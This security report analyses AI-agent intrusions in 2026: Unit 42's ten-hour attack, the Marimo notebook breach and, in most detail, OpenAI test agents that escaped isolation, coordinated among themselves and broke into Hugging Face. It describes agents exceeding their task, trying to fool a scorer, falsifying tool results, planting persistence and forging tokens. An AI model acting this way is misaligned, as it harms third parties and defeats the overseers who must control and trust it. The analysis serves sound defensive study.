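Intruders have traditionally avoided detection partly by moving slowly. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) says that lateral movement is hard to detect because of its "low and slow nature". An agent that tries a new login every few seconds is easier to detect. Unit 42 advises defenders to watch for bursts of requests, simultaneous logins, and refusals quickly followed by acceptances.

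The other way to move is through APIs. Many cloud services accept requests from anywhere on the internet, so an intruder with the right token may not need a connection to the company's internal network. The intruder also doesn't have to install anything on the company's machines. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*, a summary of Unit 42's annual review, lists APIs and OAuth tokens as common means of lateral movement. OAuth is a standard that lets one online service act on a user's behalf in another.

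An intruder's API requests can be hard to tell from legitimate work. Developers routinely copy repositories, so an intruder who copies one to search it for passwords may look like a developer setting up a new laptop. Build systems routinely run new code, so if an intruder changes the code or the build instructions, the build system may run the change with its own credentials, without the intruder ever logging in to the build machine.

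Secrets managers are especially useful to intruders because one login can lead to many others. In Microsoft's *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability*, Lambert observed that intruders often go after the controls that protect data instead of the data. A secrets manager makes a company safer by keeping passwords out of scripts and code, but Tarnside's also has arrows to payroll and to the cloud administrator account, so an intruder who can read everything in it can reach both.

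The account has permission to make each of these requests, so defenders have to look for unusual patterns. For example, a request may come from an unfamiliar address, or a program that has only ever fetched one password may request a list of all of them. If an outsider has hijacked the organisation's own agent, the requests will come from the usual address.

### The ten-hour intrusion

Most of the known steps in the intrusion that Unit 42 reported in September 2026 went through systems like these. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack in five stages but doesn't name the victim.

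The attacker broke into a web service open to the internet and used it to tunnel into the company's network. An agent then mapped the internal microservices, the small programs that together make up a larger application.

In the second stage, sub-agents searched the company's code repositories and found tokens and passwords that developers had written into the code. Some of the tokens gave access to the secrets manager, and in the third stage the attacker used them to collect the main administrative credentials stored there. Cornelißen regards this as the turning point, because access to the secrets manager made all the later stages possible.

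The attacker then ran custom workflows (sets of automated build steps) to extract keys for the company's cloud accounts. A rule against unapproved changes blocked an attempt to hide backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. The agents also set up several overlapping ways to get back in.

In the last stage, the attacker used the stolen cloud keys to run the company's AI services and carry out further steps of the attack. The company paid for the computing, and the attacker's requests could look like employees' ordinary use of AI.

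Many news stories called this a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The first version of Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* did too, but Unit 42 corrected it the next day. Cornelißen points out that the report never mentions encryption. It does mention ransom negotiations, so the attacker was demanding money in some other way. In a later revision, Unit 42 also changed its description of the entry point from a public API to a publicly accessible web service.

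According to Cruz and colleagues, the attacker used more than 50 techniques from MITRE's catalogue and didn't need a new zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The catalogue divides attacks finely, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. For example, finding passwords in files and scanning a network for services count as separate techniques. A skilled human team could have done all of this, and Cruz and colleagues stress how efficiently the attacker did it.

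Unit 42 gives a total time of under ten hours but no times for the separate stages, so the breakout time is unknown, as is how much of the total the agents spent waiting for a person. A week before the report came out, Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told reporters about what appears to be the same attack (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). He estimated that it would have taken at least ten days before AI, which agrees with the report's two weeks if he meant working days. In Kapko's article, however, the attacker exploited 50 applications along with other weaknesses, whereas the report counts techniques, and an attacker can use 50 techniques on far fewer than 50 applications.

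Cruz and colleagues' diagram shows a person playing a large role in the attack, although they write that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously". According to Cornelißen, the human set the goals, judged which routes were working, restarted blocked tasks and maintained the information that all the agents shared. The agents mapped the network, developed attacks, sorted credentials, tested access to particular kinds of system, and wrote up the results. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted by eSecurity Planet, called the attack "a human-directed intrusion in which AI orchestrated delegated tactical work".

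Some of the evidence that AI was involved comes from the attacker, who said during the negotiations that the attack used frontier models and agent frameworks built for hacking. An extortionist has reasons to exaggerate, and Cornelißen objects that Unit 42 names no model or framework and never says that it verified the claim. However, Unit 42 also found other evidence, including parallel requests to several AI agents, structured text files that passed information between agents and sessions, and scripts that it is highly confident a model wrote. This evidence makes it likely that agents did much of the work, but it doesn't show which models the attacker used or how often the human intervened.

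Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC said of the victim's systems that "the relationships between them created the exploitable path", even though each platform may have had its own controls. The company's secrets manager may have been well protected against strangers, but it accepted a token that the attacker had found in the company's own code. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 2026) describes later, similar campaigns by other attackers, in which agents used standard tools to automate intrusions on several platforms.

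### The Marimo notebook intrusion

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives the times of individual steps in a smaller intrusion on 10 May 2026, from commands that the security company Sysdig recorded. The attacker got in through a known flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a web page called a notebook. The notebook was open to the internet, and the machine it ran on held two credentials for Amazon's cloud.

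| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the notebook |
| 18:24:14 | Began collecting credentials |
| About 18:38 | Ended the notebook session |
| 19:26:31 | Sent the first request to Amazon's cloud with a stolen key |
| 19:26:52 | Began retrieving a key for remote logins from the secrets manager |
| 19:30:30 | Used that key to log in to a gateway server |
| 19:31:53 | Asked an internal database for a list of its tables |
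| 19:32:23 | Sent the last recorded request for the tables' contents |

Clark puts the first cloud request 48 minutes after the notebook session ended and 62 minutes after the credential theft began. The whole sequence took almost 69 minutes by these times, but Clark also writes that it took under an hour and, elsewhere, that the first cloud request came only four minutes after the theft. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the stolen keys from one set of tools to another during the 48-minute gap. A person may have done that by hand, which would help explain why the gap was the longest part of the intrusion.

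The attacker moved first through an API and then by remote login. The stolen cloud key gave access to the secrets manager, and the attacker requested the login key from it 21 seconds after the first cloud request. The attacker sent 12 cloud requests in 22 seconds from 11 internet addresses, using a service that runs small programs in many locations. A defender looking for many requests from a single address would probably have missed them.

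The attacker was on the gateway server for 113 seconds, in eight short sessions from six addresses. It spent the first 83 seconds looking around and found a database password in a file, then copied the data in about the last half minute. Clark writes that the attacker took the full contents of the database, although the recorded requests cover six named tables.

Clark says the sessions ran in parallel. But the commands with published times came one after another, 8 to 22 seconds apart, and some used results from earlier ones. For instance, the attacker opened the file that contained the password and used the password 13 seconds later. One agent that read each result before choosing its next action would produce roughly this pattern.

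A script can also be fast, so Clark looked for signs that something was choosing the commands during the attack. The commands limited the length of their output and put separators between results, which helps a program read the results but matters little to a person at a keyboard. One block of commands began with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." Clark argues that a prepared script wouldn't contain a thought like that, and that a person couldn't have typed commands through six addresses that fast.

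Another of Clark's arguments is weaker. The attacker requested a table called "credential" although nothing on the gateway server showed which application the database belonged to, so Clark infers that a model guessed the name. But the attacker had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and may have seen the name there. Clark accepts that a script could pick passwords out of earlier results if someone programmed it to. Together the signs make an agent the most likely explanation, at least for the gateway server, but a script that a model wrote in advance could explain more of these signs than Clark allows, including the note in Chinese. Clark doesn't identify the victim or say whether the systems belonged to a real company or were decoys set up to record attackers.

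Clark sees the intrusion as evidence of falling costs more than of new abilities. An attacker who uses scripts needs a programmer to spend time on each new kind of target, while an attacker with an agent mainly pays to run the model. If Clark is right, the lower costs matter most for organisations like Tarnside, whose particular mix of old scripts and forgotten passwords would rarely have been worth a custom attack.

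## Many agents at once and lasting access: the Hugging Face intrusion

A single agent could have carried out the Marimo intrusion, but about 700 took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. They were OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability, and no person told them to attack Hugging Face.

Three detailed accounts cover the incident. Hugging Face published a timeline on 27 July, based partly on logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, published an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.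 They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents and expect some errors remain. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public details from their report.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with safeguards on.

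The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution, because the flaw doesn't give anyone a way to the flag. According to OpenAI, there are 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among them. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, so those with an impossible task had time to look for another way to pass.

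OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. They reached the internet through a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they used the same service to leave each other messages.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas on the board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

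Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

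Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They had an AI classify the goals of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels in detail, and a record of an earlier attempt could serve both purposes. Whichever explanation is right, the agents exceeded their task with no outsider involved.

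### From public tokens to several clusters

The times below come from OpenAI's report and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, in which the IT company noze summarizes the other main chronology. The time when many agents stopped comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
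| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent posted 14 working Hugging Face user tokens on the board, after finding them in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset made a Hugging Face production server reveal its settings |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents had Hugging Face's own production credentials on the board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent ran its first command on a production worker |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters |
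| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents downloaded private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut off network access |

On 9 July the agents took over an outside machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, and made it their base. Hugging Face's chronology has agents running commands there with full control from 04:01, but OpenAI's puts the first confirmed case at 11:34.

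The production workers in the table are programs that open and process the datasets users upload. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of these workers and used the workers' credentials to get into clusters, which are groups of machines that software manages as one system. One stolen credential worked in several clusters and belonged to an account that someone had mistakenly put in the administrators' group.

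OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. According to the times in the table, they had the crucial credential in less than seven hours. OpenAI describes their access at that point as read-only, so its 13-hour figure probably covers the time until early on 12 July, when agents started their own programs in two connected clusters.

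Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 44% of them from 11 July. This count leaves out most of what the agents did on OpenAI's side, such as their work on the message board. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular. Hugging Face had no access to the transcripts that showed how many agents there were.

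Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, which escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. Unlike a worm, the OpenAI models stayed on OpenAI's computers, and a small control program on each worker fetched the models' commands and sent back results. OpenAI could have stopped every agent by stopping the test, but the control programs and stolen credentials would have remained.

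### What several hundred agents add

Agents could use one another's discoveries without having to repeat the work. Agent 38148c found the 14 user tokens and a way to make a production server reveal its settings. A second agent repeated the method and posted instructions, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the attack. At that point about 20% of the agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face, and within hours the share rose above 90%.

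A rough calculation shows how much more likely a group of agents is to succeed if they share what they find. Suppose an intruder at Tarnside needs five discoveries to get from the shared drive to payroll, and each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of making each one. With 700 agents, the chance that at least one of them makes a particular discovery is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%. If the agents share their discoveries, the chance that the group makes all five is about 0.97⁵, or 86%. If they don't share, a single agent has to make all five, and the chance that at least one of the 700 does so is about 2 in a billion.

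The calculation assumes that each agent's chances are independent. Copies of one model tend to try and miss the same things, so the real advantage is smaller than calculated. Still, the attack on Hugging Face did proceed this way. The first agent to run a command on a worker, JAN183411, used credentials and methods that other agents had posted.

The agents also learned from failures, and the board's busiest organiser asked them to report negative results as well as positive ones. In one experiment, an agent volunteered to try something that might crash its own environment, because the others wanted to know whether a crash would reset the test. It never came back, and within minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the attempt. Wijk and colleagues found many such experiments. Organisers looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take the risk.

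*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. A human team can also divide up its work this way, but its members can't treat themselves as expendable.

Refusals also did little to hinder the group. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but the others carried on. At least once, however, an agent's caution did spread. The agent had found a way to send email and considered asking a dataset's owner for access, but worried that this would amount to manipulating a real person. It asked on the board for consent or a veto, and Wijk and colleagues report that ethical objections kept the agents from going ahead.

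The operation also didn't need any particular agent to keep running. The agent that started the main board was running low on budget when it met a newer agent with the same task and far more budget left, so it passed on its notes in a file. While the newer agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newer agent.

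At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity dropped sharply, but about 23 hours later the remaining agents were downloading Hugging Face's private source code, using credentials and instructions found by agents that were no longer running.

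Here agents with separate tasks organised themselves. They set up mailboxes, assigned owners to pieces of work, and adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering. In the espionage campaign of 2025, by contrast, people built the framework that gave each sub-agent its task.

Coordination between the agents often went wrong. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its files. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages cryptographically and had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

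Mistakes also spread among the agents. Hundreds of them tried to fool a transcript check that didn't exist, because it was accepted as fact on the board. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But they can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents, who never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied.

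### How the agents kept or regained access

Hugging Face shut the agents out after less than five days, a short stay compared with those of the spies in Mandiant's cases. OpenAI's package service provides better evidence about persistence, because agents gained control of it repeatedly over several weeks.

#### Planted access

Planted access is anything an intruder adds to a system to get back in later, like the account at Tarnside whose name resembles that of a backup service. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. They then installed plug-ins, small add-on programs that let them run commands on the service.

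OpenAI had to remove both the accounts and the plug-ins to shut the agents out. The agents could still have run commands through any remaining plug-ins, or used any remaining accounts to install new plug-ins.

OpenAI also took the service offline on 5 July and started a newly built replacement early the next day. Rebuilding is safer than deleting items one by one because it removes even the items nobody has found. OpenAI also blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights.

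Less than two days after the replacement started, agents were using it to reach the internet again. They found another route through the same service, so they didn't need anything they had planted. The clean-up had removed their access and fixed one flaw, but the next agents had the same impossible tasks and still depended on that service.

The agents may also have learned in training to use the service this way, and cleaning up a server would not remove that habit. OpenAI says it trained the research model during the weeks when agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the service. Its review of the training records found that this kind of behaviour had sometimes earned a reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. The agent that started the main board in July doesn't seem to have had any information about the earlier ones, so it either came up with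 the idea independently or had picked up the habit in training.

#### Several overlapping ways back in

An intruder can also set up several independent ways to return, so that losing one makes little difference. Agents did this in the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 reported in September 2026. If an intruder has five ways back in and the defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all five only 59% of the time. Otherwise, the intruder can return and start replacing the ones the defenders closed.

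Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a single stored object the agents read at Hugging Face contained 136 production keys. OpenAI lists stolen credentials for Hugging Face's clouds, code repositories, messaging system and virtual private network (VPN), which connects approved devices outside the office to the internal network. On eleven machines, the agents also had a program that restarted itself if it stopped.

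According to Intelliway, the agents used the VPN key to enrol machines in the network 181 times, each time with a random name and a new address. Removing one of those machines would have had no lasting effect, because the agents could enrol another for as long as the key worked.

Their command and control was just as hard to block. According to noze, it used more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public service, along with text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. A company can't easily block all of these because its own staff may use the same services, and Hugging Face could hardly block its own website.

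Tarnside also has to cut off the intruder's access to the secrets manager before it changes the secrets stored there. If it changes the payroll password first, the intruder can read the new one in the secrets manager.

Defenders also have to know what the intruder took. The agents had disguised much of the data they sent out, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Replacing only those would have left the other three quarters usable. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about, then began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. It also closed the flaws the agents had used to get in and rebuilt the affected machines.

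The lockout held, as far as the published accounts show. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One posted on the board that a token was dead, which saved the others from trying it. Another mistook the error for a temporary overload and decided to wait.

#### Saved material for making new credentials

The most easily overlooked form of persistence leaves nothing running on the victim's machines. Many services sign each token with a secret key and later accept any token with a valid signature, without keeping a list of the tokens they have issued. Anyone who steals the signing key can make new tokens, including ones with administrator rights, and the service can't tell them from its own.

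On 13 July, agents stole the signing key of OpenAI's package service and used it to make themselves an administrator token. They left the key, and code for making tokens with it, in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents that had taken no part in the theft and ran on a different internal model found the key and code. They made a new token, and the service accepted it.

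OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the theft, so no clean-up had failed, but most ordinary clean-up measures would have failed here. The agents could still have made working tokens after administrators deleted their accounts or cancelled the tokens they had used. Even a rebuilt server would have accepted forged tokens if the administrators had restored the old signing key with everything else.

Replacing the key works because it makes every copy useless, wherever the copies are. It also invalidates all legitimate tokens signed with the old key, so every person and program that relies on them has to sign in again. A company that isn't sure whether anyone took the key may be tempted to delay the replacement.

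Agents used the same method against Hugging Face. They took a signing key from one of its clusters, forged a token with it, and on 12 July used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file.

Saved keys and notes also help when each agent runs for a limited time. Unlike a human intruder, who may remember where the keys are, a new agent usually starts with no memory of earlier runs. It can continue the earlier agents' work if it finds a key and a note explaining what the key is for.

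### What each company noticed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to see what was happening. In late May an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning from the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

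OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. An alert about network scanning would be easy to dismiss during a test of hacking ability, because the agents are supposed to behave like hackers. The alert should have prompted a check on whether they were staying inside the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service, and responders found the planted account and plug-ins while restoring it. But the managers in charge of incident response didn't realize how important the messages between agents were, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

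OpenAI now has software that monitors its models' reasoning during tests, and says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company made this judgement afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the result of a tool call. All were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out more skilful fakes, which would have been harder to find.

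Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. According to noze, several of its security systems raised signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, and the alerts weren't given enough priority. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after they first ran a command on one of its workers. Most of the intrusion took place over the weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

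At this point Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were. The attack had come through a Modal customer's machine and public websites, which made its origin hard to trace. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved in early July but had not yet learned that they had attacked anyone outside the company.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

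On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. The activity came from the agents that had found the saved signing key. They then gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, but they still had no reason to connect any of this with Hugging Face.

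On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, and had come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

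When OpenAI's responders cleaned up on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed the package service from that research environment.

### What happened to customers' data

The agents had enough access to do far more damage than they did. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reports that the agents opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer models, datasets, packages or hosted applications.

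The agents also read an internal database of the dataset server. noze writes that they changed nothing in it, and that network records rule out a bulk copy. They did download four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code.

But "accessed" can mean more than read. OpenAI reports that agents copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face so that other agents could collect it. They encrypted at least one private archive before uploading it. In another case, OpenAI reports that an agent put a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI doesn't say whether those rows were encrypted.

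An agent also made a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which triggered an automatic build. The change never became part of the product, and Hugging Face's review of its published software found no tampering.

OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. But the agents used tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, took over the Modal customer's rented machine, and stored stolen credentials in someone else's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name. Modal confirmed that the agents hadn't broken into its own platform.

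These findings come mainly from the two companies involved. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main conclusions, but the study by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover how much data the agents reached.

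## How much faster than humans, and how much of that is due to AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not especially quick. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from a period of just under 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds for about 700 agents combined. On 11 July, the busiest day, the average was one every 11 seconds. The log is incomplete, so the true rate may have been higher. A skilled person can type commands at about the recorded rate for a while, but not for four and a half days.

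### Deciding, executing and waiting

An intruder spends time deciding what to do next, doing it, and waiting. A person decides by reading the last result, thinking and typing, while a model processes the result and generates text. Execution takes about as long for both, because a network scan or a large download doesn't run faster when a model starts it. Waiting is everything else, such as sleep, a 20-minute build job, or the time until an operator approves the next step.

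An agent saves time mainly by deciding faster and by not needing the pauses that humans need. It saves no time when it has to wait for a person. In the Marimo intrusion, the 48-minute gap that a person may have caused made up about 70% of the total time.

Running several agents at once can shorten an attack further, but only the parts of it that they can do side by side. Let T_serial be the time taken by steps that have to follow one another, T_parallel the time one agent would need for the work that can be divided, and k the number of agents. The total time is then:

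T = T_serial + T_parallel / k

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about computer processors in 1967.

Suppose an intruder at Tarnside Freight wants to get from the shared drive to payroll through the booking server, the code repository, the build system and the secrets manager. One agent takes 12 seconds to search a file for passwords, so searching 3,000 files takes it 600 minutes. The remaining steps take 60 minutes, including 40 minutes of waiting for the build system to finish two runs.

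| Agents | Searching files | Steps that depend on each other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 minutes | 60 minutes | 11 hours |
| 10 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 700 | Under 1 minute | 60 minutes | 61 minutes |

The first nine extra agents save nine hours, but the last 600 save only about five minutes. The attack takes at least an hour however many agents the intruder adds, because the agents can't log in to the booking server until one of them finds its password, and the build system always takes 20 minutes per run. Within that hour, a faster model would speed up only the decisions.

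If the operator reviews the results for 30 minutes before the agents access payroll, those 30 minutes also go into T_serial. The review lengthens the attack by about 5% with one agent and by 45% with 100. Attackers therefore have more incentive to drop human approval as they add agents, even though they rely on people to catch results the agents invent.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the work divides evenly and that coordination takes no time. The agents at Hugging Face overwrote one another's files and spent days on a transcript check that didn't exist.

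### Commands per minute

The most detailed measurements of agents in real attacks come from Dekel and Fakterman, who tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each one, the attackers planted a web shell, a small program on a web server that runs whatever commands someone sends it, and then handed the attack to an agent. According to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds when the agent took over from a person.

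This is a ratio of 17 to 1, the source of the headline figure in The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*. In an attack from the same study, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. The newspaper treats this result as equivalent to the 1.4 seconds, but it works out to one command every 10.5 seconds.

Both numbers can be correct. If most commands come in quick bursts and the agent sometimes pauses for a minute or more, the pauses raise the average while the median stays short. The agents in these campaigns arranged their commands under section headings, which suggests that a model often wrote a whole batch at once and the server then ran it. The model therefore probably didn't make a new decision every 1.4 seconds during the bursts.

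A person who sent a command every 23.9 seconds without a break would need about 5 hours and 20 minutes for 800 commands, only 2.3 times as long as the agent took. People also have long gaps between commands, so the true ratio is probably higher, but this doesn't show that the whole attack went 17 times as fast.

CrowdStrike's figures imply a larger difference. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on tracking attackers, estimates that people at keyboards issue dozens of commands an hour and agents about 1,500 (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*). Someone who sent a command every 23.9 seconds without stopping would send 150 an hour, so a person who sends only dozens probably spends much of the hour reading, thinking or doing something else. The comparison is rough because the two companies studied different intrusions.

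Meyers also described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, used by a group CrowdStrike calls VAULT PANDA (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). In July 2026 an agent attacked one of Amazon's honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do. It completed the attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, with 94 recorded events and no syntax errors. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said the agent could respond in under half a second. At that speed, 94 responses would take less than 47 seconds in total, so most of the 12 minutes must have gone on slower decisions or waiting for commands to finish.

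| Case | Actions counted | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAULT PANDA's agent | 1,100 commands | 58 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| Agent in Amazon's honeypot | 94 events | 12 minutes 42 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Unit 42's campaign with 140 active minutes | About 800 different commands | 140 minutes, spread over two days | 10.5 seconds |
| Hugging Face, all agents together | About 17,600 actions | Just under 108 hours | 22 seconds |
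| Unit 42's 12-day campaign | More than 8,000 commands | 12 days | About 130 seconds |

The rows measure different things, and the averages depend heavily on whether the period includes idle time. The agent in Unit 42's long campaign was slower over all 12 days than the median person at a keyboard. People probably caused some of the idle time. Faisal reports that in these campaigns a human chose the objective, supplied the foothold and made the strategic decisions, such as targeting the payment system.

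All of these rates are slow compared with ordinary software, which can send thousands of requests a second. The agents were faster than humans because they paused less between commands, didn't need to sleep and could work in parallel.

### Comparisons with human teams

To work out how much faster a whole attack was, someone has to estimate how long people would have taken. So far, these estimates have come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. One is Unit 42's estimate that the ten-hour intrusion would have taken people about two weeks.

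*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes another case, from the Israeli security company Sygnia, in which a lone attacker broke into a company's Amazon cloud systems to extort money. The attack took 72 hours, and Sygnia thinks it would have taken weeks without AI. The attacker obtained a cloud key through a weakness in an internet-facing application, then used AI to find more credentials, set up ways to return, copy databases, and disrupt services to show the victim what the attacker could do. The AI worked on these four tasks at the same time. All the techniques were familiar, and the victim had gaps in its monitoring, permissions and handling of secrets.

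Doing four tasks at once can make that part of an attack at most four times as fast, and only if the tasks all take equally long. The attacker may have gained as much time by not stopping. If the agents worked through the nights, they could have fitted nine eight-hour working days into 72 hours without making any decision faster than a person would.

Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) describes a ransomware attack that Unit 42 simulated using AI at every stage. The attack went from first compromise to data theft in 25 minutes, which the company calls a hundredfold increase in speed. The baseline seems to be the average time to data theft in real incidents in 2024, which was two days, or 115 times as long.

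That comparison favours the simulation, because real intruders may wait to avoid attention or to deal with other victims, and testers have no reason to do either. In one in five real incidents, intruders took data in under an hour, and the simulation's 25 minutes is perhaps twice as fast as that. The average time in real incidents had also dropped from nine days in 2021 to two in 2024, before the first well-documented intrusions by agents.

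Zealot, a later system built by Yahav Festinger and Chen Doytshman of Palo Alto Networks, took two to three minutes to go from first gaining access to stealing data, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, a supervising agent assigns work to three specialists, for infrastructure mapping, web applications and cloud services, and all four share a record of their findings. Given a single instruction, Zealot broke into a test environment on Google's cloud, stole a credential, found a database, gave itself a permission it lacked and copied the data.

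SecurityBuzz's *What Zealot Reveals About AI's Cloud Offensive Capabilities* explains that the testers wanted evidence to replace the speculation that followed Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. Zealot shows that agents can complete a chain of dependent steps in minutes. But Unit 42 had planted the weaknesses beforehand, so Zealot had little to search for and met few dead ends. Its two to three minutes are therefore nearly all T_serial in the formula. An intruder in an unfamiliar company would also need time to search.

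### Breakout times

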